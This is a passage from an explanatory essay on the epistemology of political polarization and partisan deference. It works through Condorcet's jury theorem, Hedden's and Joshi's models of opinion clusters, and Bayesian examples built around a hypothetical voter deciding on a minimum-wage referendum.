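Ben: (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.14

Ann is now more confident in both claims and Ben is less confident in both, though neither made a mistake. People rarely get news in this form, but news about a research institute that vouches for both claims could have a similar effect.

So we can explain an opposite cluster without assuming that its members have a strange psychology. A partisan lacks a reason to think that the process misled the other camp rather than their own.

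### Condorcet's theorem and a crowd of independent thinkers

Hedden offers such a reason, at least in principle, using an idea from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group that votes on a yes-or-no question. Suppose that each of *n* voters, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the votes are independent, so one voter's success makes another's no more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

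P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. This probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65 percent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 percent, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

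Hedden applies the idea to whole packages of answers. In the model, some people think for themselves and are better than chance on every question. Others copy every answer of one of several randomly chosen opinion leaders. The leaders are independent thinkers, no more accurate than the other independent thinkers.

If an independent thinker has probability *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly, the probability that they give one particular set of answers, with *m* right and the others wrong, is *p*^*m* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*). For ten questions and 60 percent competence, the probabilities are as follows.

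| One particular set of answers | Probability for one thinker | Expected number among a million thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten right | 0.0060 | 6,047 |
| One particular answer wrong | 0.0040 | 4,031 |
| Two particular answers wrong | 0.0027 | 2,687 |
| Four particular answers wrong | 0.0012 | 1,194 |
| All ten wrong | 0.0001 | 105 |

Hardly anyone gets all ten questions right, and a typical thinker gets six. But there are 210 different ways to get exactly six right, so the people who do are divided among many sets of answers. The most common single set is the fully correct one, even though the people who hold it did not coordinate.

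Now suppose one leader who, like a typical thinker, has six right answers gains 10,000 followers. With the 1,194 people who reached the same answers by themselves, the leader's set has 11,194 holders, nearly twice as many as the fully correct set. There are now two clusters that arose in different ways, which is Hedden's answer to the suspicion that if one cluster formed around a leader, the other must have too.

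This is also a reply to Lewis and Lewis. A person picked at random has a 0.6 percent chance of being right about everything, as orthogonality would suggest. But of the 17,241 people who hold one of the two main sets of views, 6,047, or 35 percent, are right about everything.

The followers in this world are right 60 percent of the time, like everybody else, so they aren't anti-reliable. Hedden points out that real parties also agree on many things, such as the wrongness of slavery, the legality of interracial marriage and the need for driver's licenses. Nobody thinks of these as political issues any more because the parties agree about them. If a typical leader gets 15 of 25 questions right and the other camp gets all 25 right, the two agree on those 15 and disagree on the other ten. Someone who looks only at the disagreements will see the leader's followers being wrong every time, even though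 they are better than chance overall.

This is a good answer to step 3, but the simple model can't easily produce both a sizable cluster around the truth and a rival that opposes it on many issues. At 60 percent competence, an independent thinker has about a three in a million chance of getting all 25 questions right, so the cluster around the truth would be almost invisible. At 90 percent competence, the cluster would be large, about 72,000 people in a million, but a typical leader would get only two or three questions wrong, too few for the parties to disagree on ten.

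### Right about everything, or about each thing

Hedden and Joshi answer different questions, though their conclusions sound like opposites. Suppose two clusters are similar in size, one of them formed around the truth, and a member of one has no evidence about which cluster that is. The member should have about an even chance of being right about everything, but should also put only about even odds on each answer the clusters dispute. Here is how these odds change for someone with 60 percent competence and ten disputed questions.

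| | Before learning of the clusters | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten answers are right | 0.6% | About 50% |
| Chance that any particular answer is right | 60% | About 50% |
| Expected number of right answers | 6 | 5 |

Both changes can happen together because the person's ten answers are now probably all right or all wrong. Before, being wrong about one didn't make the person any more or less likely to be wrong about the others.

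For most purposes the second row matters more. Someone voting on a minimum-wage referendum needs to know how likely their view of the minimum wage is to be right, and the odds that they are also right about guns don't help. In Hedden's model, a partisan with no other evidence should be less confident in that view, as Joshi also argues. Confidence rises only for the package as a whole and for the answers on which the clusters agree, and those answers become almost certain in the model.

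The 50 percent chance of being right about everything also depends on one of the two main clusters having formed around the truth. Let *t* be the probability that one of them did. If neither did, assume that each side is equally likely to be right on each disputed question, independently of the rest. The chance that a given side is right about all ten is then

*t*/2 + (1 − *t*)/1,024

If *t* is 1, this is 50 percent, and if *t* is 0.1, it is about 5 percent. It stays above the original 0.6 percent as long as *t* is more than about 0.01. Hedden's main conclusion therefore holds even if we doubt the parties a great deal, but the chance that a particular disputed answer is right is one half for any value of *t*.

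### Is either party close to the truth?

Hedden accepts that the truth may lie in some smaller cluster outside the two parties. The argument that it lies in one of the parties' clusters depends first on independent thinkers doing better than chance on every question, not just on average. Suppose they are right 80 percent of the time on six easy questions and 30 percent of the time on four questions where first impressions mislead, for an average of 60 percent. Among a million such thinkers, about 2,100 would get all ten questions right. About 63,000 would get the six easy ones right and the four misleading ones wrong, so independent thought would create a large cluster around a wrong set of answers.

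Some questions are misleading, and Kahan's table was one. Joshi mentions the economist Bryan Caplan's evidence that the public disagrees systematically with economists about trade, profits and employment, and suggests that intuitions formed in the small groups of our ancestors could explain the disagreement. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives Kahan's reason for doubting that voters are competent, which is that a false political belief does little harm to the person who holds it. It treats a jury in a criminal trial as a different case.

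Independence is just as doubtful, since people who think for themselves often read the same reports. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites an argument by the philosopher Franz Dietrich that the premises of Condorcet's theorem can't be justified at the same time. Roughly, people plausibly do better than chance across questions in general, but their votes aren't independent, because on some questions the available evidence misleads everyone. Votes on one particular question, given its evidence, may well be independent, but then we no longer know that people do better than chance on it.

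When both clusters rely on the same evidence, it is also risky to be nearly certain of what they agree on. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulation, a community without distrust sometimes settled unanimously on the worse method because an early run of bad results stopped everyone from testing the better one. American liberals and conservatives who followed politics closely mostly agreed about the Vietnam War before they split over it.

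The parties' histories give a more specific reason for doubt, which Hedden credits to the philosopher Daniel Greco. If a party reverses its position on a question whose answer hasn't changed, it was wrong either before or after. Republican and Democratic voters swapped relative positions on abortion, and many Republicans stopped supporting free trade after 2016. People who had worked out the truth for themselves should have kept their views when their leaders changed position, but many Danish voters followed their leaders. The pattern looks much more like Hedden's followers than his independent thinkers. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) likewise considers the opinions of political elites the simplest explanation of clustering.

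Differences between countries also suggest that partisan clusters don't come from independent thinkers converging on the truth. If they did, similar combinations of views should appear in many countries, at least on questions such as homosexuality, where the right answer presumably doesn't depend on the country. But the American combination of cultural and economic views is unusual.

This evidence doesn't prove that every party member takes their opinions from the party. Verlan Lewis comes close to claiming this when he says that opinions don't correlate among people who don't know what "left" and "right" currently stand for. O'Brian's polls suggest that Lewis is wrong, but a shared attitude toward social groups could explain their results as easily as an ability to find the truth.

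Hedden suggests that the shape of a cluster might show how it arose. In the worked example, the truth has 6,047 believers and each set with one error has 4,031, so the cluster around the truth slopes gently. The leader's set has 11,194 holders and its nearest neighbors have at most about 1,800, so a cluster of followers should look like a spike. Many real party supporters hold most but not all of their party's views, which looks more like a slope. But Hedden admits that followers would also produce a slope if they copied their leader on most questions instead of all. Errors in survey answers would flatten a spike too.

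### How far direct evidence can help

A member of a cluster may have evidence beyond the fact of membership. Hedden thinks the most important kind is direct evidence on the issue, such as studies of how a minimum wage affects employment. This evidence could justify much more than 50 percent confidence in a disputed answer.

Joshi is warier, because a partisan's impression of the direct evidence may itself be distorted. Suppose you read some statistics on pet therapy and conclude that it works. You then learn that the researchers had primed some participants beforehand, and that most of the primed participants concluded that it works while most of the others concluded that it doesn't. You don't know whether you were primed. You can't rule it out by pointing to how compelling the statistics seem, because they would seem compelling if you had been primed. You should therefore be less confident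 that pet therapy works, even if the statistics really do support it.

Studying the evidence should restore a person's confidence only as far as they can read it correctly. Suppose the clustering of opinions has left someone at even odds on a question, and they then study the evidence with an open mind. If they read such evidence correctly 60 percent of the time, they should be 60 percent confident in their conclusion, and if 90 percent of the time, 90 percent confident. Careful reading could justify a firm opinion on a question that depends on simple, well-measured facts. On the effects of the minimum wage, where economists still disagree, an amateur probably could not get much above 60 percent.

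When this calculation accounts for bias, a conclusion that goes against the reader's party deserves slightly more trust than one that favors it. For example, a reader might be right 70 percent of the time when the truth suits their party and 45 percent of the time when it doesn't. If this reader concludes that their party is right, the probability that it is right is 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.55), or 56 percent. If the reader concludes that the other party is right, the probability is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 percent.

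People might also get evidence from introspecting about how they formed their views. In Hedden's example, independent thinkers in one of the two clusters have an 84 percent chance of being in the one around the truth (6,047 ÷ 7,241). People who know they copied a leader should become almost certain that the other cluster is right. But that conclusion could be badly wrong if both clusters had formed around leaders. People also seldom know which kind of thinker they are, and Cohen's students did not.

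Joshi suggests that partisans lower their confidence, move to less extreme positions (a $12 minimum wage instead of $15, for example) and look for the evidence that people on the other side have seen. Joshi doesn't recommend simply switching sides on a few opinions, because someone who did this with four beliefs picked at random would leave the cluster but be no more rational than a person who reads tea leaves. The reason to follow this advice is strongest for people who hold a whole package of views with great confidence. The argument may not apply to libertarians and Marxists, because they can plausibly derive their views from a core principle.

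It is unclear whether reading the other side would help. Traldi's *Political Beliefs* describes research finding that few people, even in the United States, got their online news only from their own side, and that exposure to opposing views on social media seemed able to push partisans further apart. People may need to study the best opposing arguments rather than the most widely shared ones.

Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, sets aside the worry about anti-reliability by assuming that neither side does worse than chance. Disagreement should still lower a person's confidence somewhat, though not necessarily to the midpoint between the two sides. Joshi finds no similarly neat rule for a citizen whose opponents refuse to gather evidence in a more balanced way. Most voters also lack the time to study ten disputed issues thoroughly, so on most of them they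 have to decide whom to believe.

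## Taking political views from people on one's own side

Nora, a hypothetical voter, cleans hospital wards and usually votes Democratic. Next month her state will vote on raising its minimum wage to $15 an hour. Economists disagree about the effects, and Nora has perhaps one free evening to study them. The Democratic Party and most of her friends support the increase, so she decides it's a good idea.

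Woodard's *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?* sets out the usual argument that Nora has no better choice, then criticizes it. Nora could work out the answer herself, hold no opinion, or believe what someone else believes. She can't work it out in an evening, and a little amateur research could leave her worse off, since beginners quickly become overconfident. Holding no opinion lets other people set the minimum wage for her, so it isn't neutral. That leaves believing someone else, and although it is often hard to tell who the real experts are, it is easy to tell who belongs to one's own party.

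### Shared values as a reason for trust

Whether the minimum wage should be $15 depends partly on how it would affect jobs and prices, and partly on how to weigh a raise for many workers against lost jobs for a few. Economists have no special authority on the second part. Rini argues that party membership reveals roughly what a person values, so Nora, a Democrat, has a reason to think that other Democrats will weigh these things as she would. If they also know more than she does, they may have reached the answer she would reach with more time to study the issue.

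On this view, Nora uses her party somewhat like a calculator. Suppose Senator Bernie Sanders says a $15 minimum wage would reduce poverty without costing jobs. If Nora believes him, she relies on his knowledge of the facts. If she believes there *should* be a $15 minimum wage because Sanders says so, she also relies on his judgment of what matters, and many philosophers think people shouldn't hand over their moral judgment. But if she already shares his values, she hands over very little of that judgment. Brinkmann's *In Defence of Non-Ideal Political Deference* (2020) argues that most real political deference is of this milder kind, and that political problems are difficult enough to require a division of labor anyway.

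The philosopher Neil Levy adds that people choose whom to believe by judging both competence and goodwill, and that a shared political outlook is a sign of goodwill. In *Democratic Group Cognition*, Lepoutre responds to the worry that voters treat politics as sports fans treat their team by arguing that members of a social group share experiences, and so know and care about things that outsiders miss. Nora's friends, for instance, may know from their own jobs how employers cut hours when wages go up.

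### When the party supplies the values

Woodard replies that the calculator works only if Nora had her values before she had her party. Goren found that Americans' party identity changed their core political values, such as support for limited government or equal opportunity, but that those values did not change their party identity. In a later experiment, Republicans who learned that Democrats favored equal opportunity lowered their own support for it by more than Democrats raised theirs. If Nora learned from the Democrats how to weigh wages against jobs, their sharing her values is no reason to trust them, because she would have come to share their values whatever they stood for.

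Woodard also cites Levendusky's finding about people whose party and issue positions no longer matched. They changed their position in 53 percent of cases and their party in only 28 percent. This is weaker evidence, because a person can change position on a policy and keep the same values. Van Doorn (2024) makes this point in *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information*, arguing that such voters may simply be taking the word of politicians who know more. Goren's results are harder to explain this way.

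People's values have to come from somewhere, and Woodard asks why a party should be a better source than religion, race or gender. Van Doorn thinks the comparison is misleading because many people's politics already comes from their class, race or region. If Nora is a Democrat because most low-paid workers she knows are, her party reflects something about her situation. But *The Problem Is Epistemic the Solution Is Not* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that people rarely choose their groups for their record of being right about politics, and that their existing loyalties would bias any attempt to do so.

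### Does it work?

Nora might not care where her values came from, provided her party usually leads her to the vote she would cast if she were fully informed. Political scientists call casting that vote "voting correctly". Woodard reports experiments by Lau and Redlawsk in which shortcuts such as party labels helped people who knew a lot about politics but made people who knew little vote less correctly. When the opposing candidate didn't fit the party's stereotype, even knowledgeable people's chance of voting correctly fell from 77 to 58 percent.

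Lavine and colleagues asked partisans to choose between policies. Without party labels, people usually chose the policy closer to their own stated values. When their party endorsed the other policy, they were more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the closer one. This happened only among partisans who felt uniformly warm toward their own party and cold toward the other, not among those with mixed feelings.

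Trust in one's own side can also spread to subjects unrelated to politics. In a 2019 experiment by Marks and colleagues, people sorted invented shapes and could ask others for help. They preferred to ask people who shared their politics, even when they could see that others were more accurate. Van Doorn suggests participants may have expected people like themselves to take a silly task more seriously. That is possible, but they had direct evidence of accuracy and gave it too little weight.

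Van Doorn argues that people who only want the truth would still trust their own side more, and that this explains much of the clustering of opinions. If Nora believes Democrats about wages, guns and the climate because she thinks they are usually right, her views will match theirs on all three even if she has no wish to fit in. Some experiments support this. Fowler and Howell found that people moved toward positions taken by the other party's leader as well as their own, and in another study people rejected implausible headlines even when these came from their own side. A person who only wanted to belong would have less reason to do either. But Van Doorn grants that both motives probably play a part in most real cases, and that people who seek the truth can give a shared party too much weight when judging whom to trust.

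For Nora, the motive matters less than the result. Woodard imagines James, who believes whatever his parents say because he wants them to love him. They happen to be right about everything, so his beliefs are true, but he doesn't hold them for a good reason. A rational belief can also be false. Levy accepts in *Response to Commentators* that if the authorities in a society endorsed white supremacy, an ordinary person with little evidence against it could rationally believe it. So even if Nora's trust is rational in this sense, the measure may still be a bad idea.

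### Having fewer opinions

Woodard proposes Political Minimalism, the idea that citizens should form fewer political beliefs and hold them less firmly. Nora could study one subject she cares about, such as hospital staffing, and keep an open mind about the rest. If she has to act on a question she hasn't studied, she could go along with a position without fully believing it. Woodard also favors changes that would make party loyalty less emotional, such as having more parties, and mentions Alex Guerrero's more radical proposal to replace elected politicians with many single-issue legislatures chosen by lottery.

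Specializing is good advice, but it doesn't tell Nora how to vote next month. If she leaves the wage question blank, people who know as little as she does but are more confident will have more say. Joshi discusses a related difficulty. If one side moderates its views after noticing disagreement and the other refuses to, policy shifts toward the side that didn't. The philosopher Alex Worsnip suggests that people moderate their beliefs but vote according to their own reading of the evidence, so that elections still draw on everybody's judgment. But Nora has no reading of her own, so her vote would only repeat the party's view.

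### Distrust that spreads from one issue to another

So far Nora has had reasons to trust Democrats. Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* gives her a reason to distrust Republicans, even on subjects unrelated to those she knows they disagree with her about. Suppose she is sure that human activity is warming the climate. Her coworker Rafael agrees, but another coworker, Tom, does not. Rafael tells her a $15 minimum wage would help people like them, while Tom tells her it would cost jobs. Nora could reason as follows.

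1. I am right about the climate, so Tom is wrong about it.
2. Tom must have reasoned badly or had misleading evidence.
3. People who reason badly about one subject are somewhat more likely to reason badly about another, and people with misleading evidence about one subject are somewhat more likely to have it about another.
4. So I have some reason to suspect Tom's reasoning or evidence about wages.
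5. So, other things being equal, I should trust Tom less about wages.

None of this applies to Rafael, so Nora should lean toward his view. If many people reason this way, opinions on climate and wages will become correlated, though neither issue bears on the other and nobody has been unreasonable.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Tom may get his information about both subjects from the same television channel. Even if he gets it from two channels, his trust in one bad source suggests that he doesn't choose sources carefully. He may have been unlucky, but Nora can't be certain of that, so some suspicion remains.

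A single disagreement has a small effect. Suppose Nora thinks each coworker is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 70 percent of the time on any question, or a poor one, who is right half the time. She starts out undecided about wages. If she is certain that Rafael is right about the climate, then by Bayes' theorem she should be 54 percent confident that he is right about wages. If the two coworkers had already given opposite answers on five such issues, and she was certain that Rafael was right every time, she should be 66 percent confident.

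The argument fails if Nora starts out unsure about the climate. With these figures, if she was only 60 percent sure before she heard from Rafael or Tom, her confidence in Rafael's view of wages should be only 51 percent, and if she was at 50 percent, her confidence in his view shouldn't change at all. Similarly, Dellsén accepts that if Nora and Tom are equally well placed to judge the climate, and each responds to their disagreement by moving to the same middle position, neither has grounds to distrust the other. Dellsén thinks this rarely happens, since few people are exactly equal as judges and most don't change their position. Step 3 can also fail. If Tom is wrong about the climate, that is little reason to doubt that he understands his own finances, because he doesn't learn about those from television.

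A more serious problem is that Nora may have taken her view of the climate from the Democrats too. If so, Rafael's agreement shows only that they listen to the same people, and she can't use it to check whether those people are reliable. Tom can go through the same five steps, starting from his own certainty, and come to distrust Nora. Dellsén doesn't deny this, and concludes that what is reasonable for each person can be bad for the community, so the remedy should come more from institutions such as the media than from correcting individuals.

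In simulations by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, agents were more likely to copy neighbors they had more in common with. Under some assumptions, communities of 10,000 ended up with only about two groups on average, which Dellsén suggests may shed light on American politics. Axelrod's agents copied cultural traits and didn't weigh evidence, so the resemblance to American politics is loose. Nora, unlike the agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulation of factions, doesn't have to discount Tom's evidence about the climate itself.

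It makes sense to distrust other people's judgment only up to a point. Joshi calculates that someone who is right 90 percent of the time should lower their confidence to 86 percent even when the person disagreeing is right only 60 percent of the time. If Nora thought Republicans did worse than chance, she would have to become less sure that the airport needed a bigger parking lot when both parties said it did.

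### Drifting apart by reasonable steps

Nora's friends will also give her arguments, and she can guess what these will lead her to believe. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, tries to explain how someone could foresee this and still reason well. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen of the welfare experiments) was choosing between graduate study at Oxford and Harvard. He had no opinion on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Most students at Oxford thought so and most at Harvard didn't, so he could predict his future opinion from his choice of university.

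On the standard Bayesian account, a rational person can't expect tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident, because they should then already be more confident today. Dorst argues that this rule doesn't hold when evidence is ambiguous, that is, when a reasonable person can't be sure how to respond to it.

His example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a coin and shows you a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET. If the coin landed heads, some English word fits, and if it landed tails, none does. Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one. There are three possible outcomes:

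| Outcome | Chance | Confidence in heads, standard account | Confidence in heads, Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and you find it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and you miss it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard account, you learn only that you found nothing, so the second and third outcomes should leave you equally doubtful. Dorst thinks you can also notice hints that a string looks like a word, without being sure you have read them correctly. You should respond to these hints, and your confidence will then be at least as close to the truth in every case as it would be on the standard account. But because success is easier to recognize than failure, your average confidence in heads will rise, and you know before you start that it will.

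In one experiment, half the participants saw solvable puzzles when a coin landed heads and the other half when it landed tails. On average, the first group ended up 57.7 percent confident of heads and the second 36.3 percent. Confidence diverged much less in a comparison group that drew marbles from urns, where the evidence also varied in strength but was never ambiguous.

Dorst compares looking for a missing word to looking for a flaw in a study. If Nora's friends read a study in which a higher minimum wage cost jobs, they will look hard for mistakes, and people are better at finding flaws in evidence they disagree with. The mistakes they find are real, so each search teaches them something, but after years of this they will know many flaws in one side's studies and few in the other's. Nora could also drift more passively. People recognize good arguments more easily than bad ones, so someone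 who hears arguments from only one side will tend to move toward it. If the same friends supply her arguments about wages, guns and immigration, she will probably drift toward their views on all three.

The argument is weaker than it first seems. In Dorst's proof, people forget the details of each puzzle and remember only their verdict. At the start, they would also expect their final opinion to be *less* accurate than their present one. Dorst accepts that someone choosing a rule to follow for life would do better to examine both sides equally, and says the theory shows only that real polarization *might* be rational. The experiment shows that ambiguous puzzles push people apart, but this could happen whether they reason well or badly. Since Nora can choose a rule to follow for life, the theory gives her a reason to ask for the best case against the increase before she listens to more friends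 who support it.

### Ten thousand people who count as twenty

Nora may feel reassured that so many people agree with her. The more they share the same mistakes, the less their agreement should reassure her, and a simple formula shows roughly how large this effect is.

Suppose *n* people each estimate how many jobs the measure would cost. Their errors all have the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ². To get the variance of the average, divide by *n*²:

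σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent people has variance σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the *n* are worth:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| People who agree | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Each person's error has a part that others share and a part that is their own. Averaging removes the second part but not the first. If a typical individual's estimate is off by 100,000 jobs, the average of ten thousand independent estimates would be off by about 1,000. If the errors had a correlation of only 0.05, the average would be off by about 22,000. At that correlation, the average of ten thousand people, or even a million, is about as accurate as the average of twenty independent people.

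The correlation in the formula, *r*, is between people's errors, so two people who agree because both are right don't reduce each other's weight. The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated. It applies to averages rather than yes-or-no votes, though Condorcet's theorem, which covers such votes, depends on independence for a similar reason. Nobody can measure *r* for opinions on the minimum wage without knowing the right answer, but 0.05 seems modest for people who follow the same politicians and news.

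Levy thinks a lack of independence matters less than many people suppose, because hardly anyone repeats a claim without considering whether it is plausible. This is a good point. Suppose each of Nora's friends would accept a claim from the party 80 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. One friend's acceptance is weak evidence. But if ten friends judge the claim separately and all accept it, Nora's confidence in it should rise from 50 to about 95 percent, even though they all heard it from the same source.

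However, the ten judgments have to be independent. If the friends test the claim against beliefs they all took from the party, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so an eighth friend's acceptance will add little evidence to the first seven. Nora also has to hear from friends who rejected the claim. Levy says that a sensible person's confidence will fall when fewer people around them believe something. But if friends who doubt the claim keep quiet to avoid an argument, she won't notice that fewer of them believe it.

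### What Nora could check

Nora can't study the minimum wage properly in one evening, but she may have time to check the record of a commentator or politician she tends to believe. She could look for predictions they made before earlier wage increases. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the commentator is right 70 percent of the time or is guessing, and so right half the time. Seven correct predictions out of ten should make her 69 percent confident that the commentator isn't guessing. That is a modest gain, and few commentators make ten predictions clear enough to check. A record on election results or foreign policy would be even weaker evidence of their reliability on wages.

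It is easier to find out whether the source ever disagrees with the party. The table compares two invented commentators. Nora starts out 50 percent confident that the party is right.

| | Loyal commentator | Independent commentator |
|---|---|---|
| Backs the party when it is right | 95% | 90% |
| Backs the party when it is wrong | 90% | 50% |
| Nora's confidence in the party if the commentator backs it | 51% | 64% |
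| Nora's confidence in the party if the commentator opposes it | 33% | 17% |

Nora learns almost nothing from the loyal commentator's support, since the commentator would have given it anyway. She learns much more when either commentator disagrees with the party, which fits Afrouzi and colleagues' finding about unexpected messages from party leaders. But a commentator who breaks with the party at random, to look independent, is no more useful than one who never does. Nora should look for breaks that later turned out to be justified.

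She could also ask whether she would have opposed the increase if the Democrats had opposed it. People answer such questions badly. Cohen's students, for example, wrongly denied that party labels had influenced them. She can test herself by reading another measure on the same ballot before finding out who supports it, writing down her opinion and a reason, and then looking up the endorsements. If she changes her mind to match her party and finds a new reason, she has probably done the same with the minimum wage.

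She may still have been right to follow the party, since someone who trusts a good weather forecast would have believed the opposite forecast just as readily. But her confidence should then be no higher than the party's reliability on questions like this one. If she thinks the Democrats are right about disputed economic policies 60 percent of the time, she should be about 60 percent confident in the increase, however convincing her reasons for it seem. If a friend asks what she thinks of the measure, she should mention that she is going by the party, so that the friend doesn't count hers as a separate opinion.
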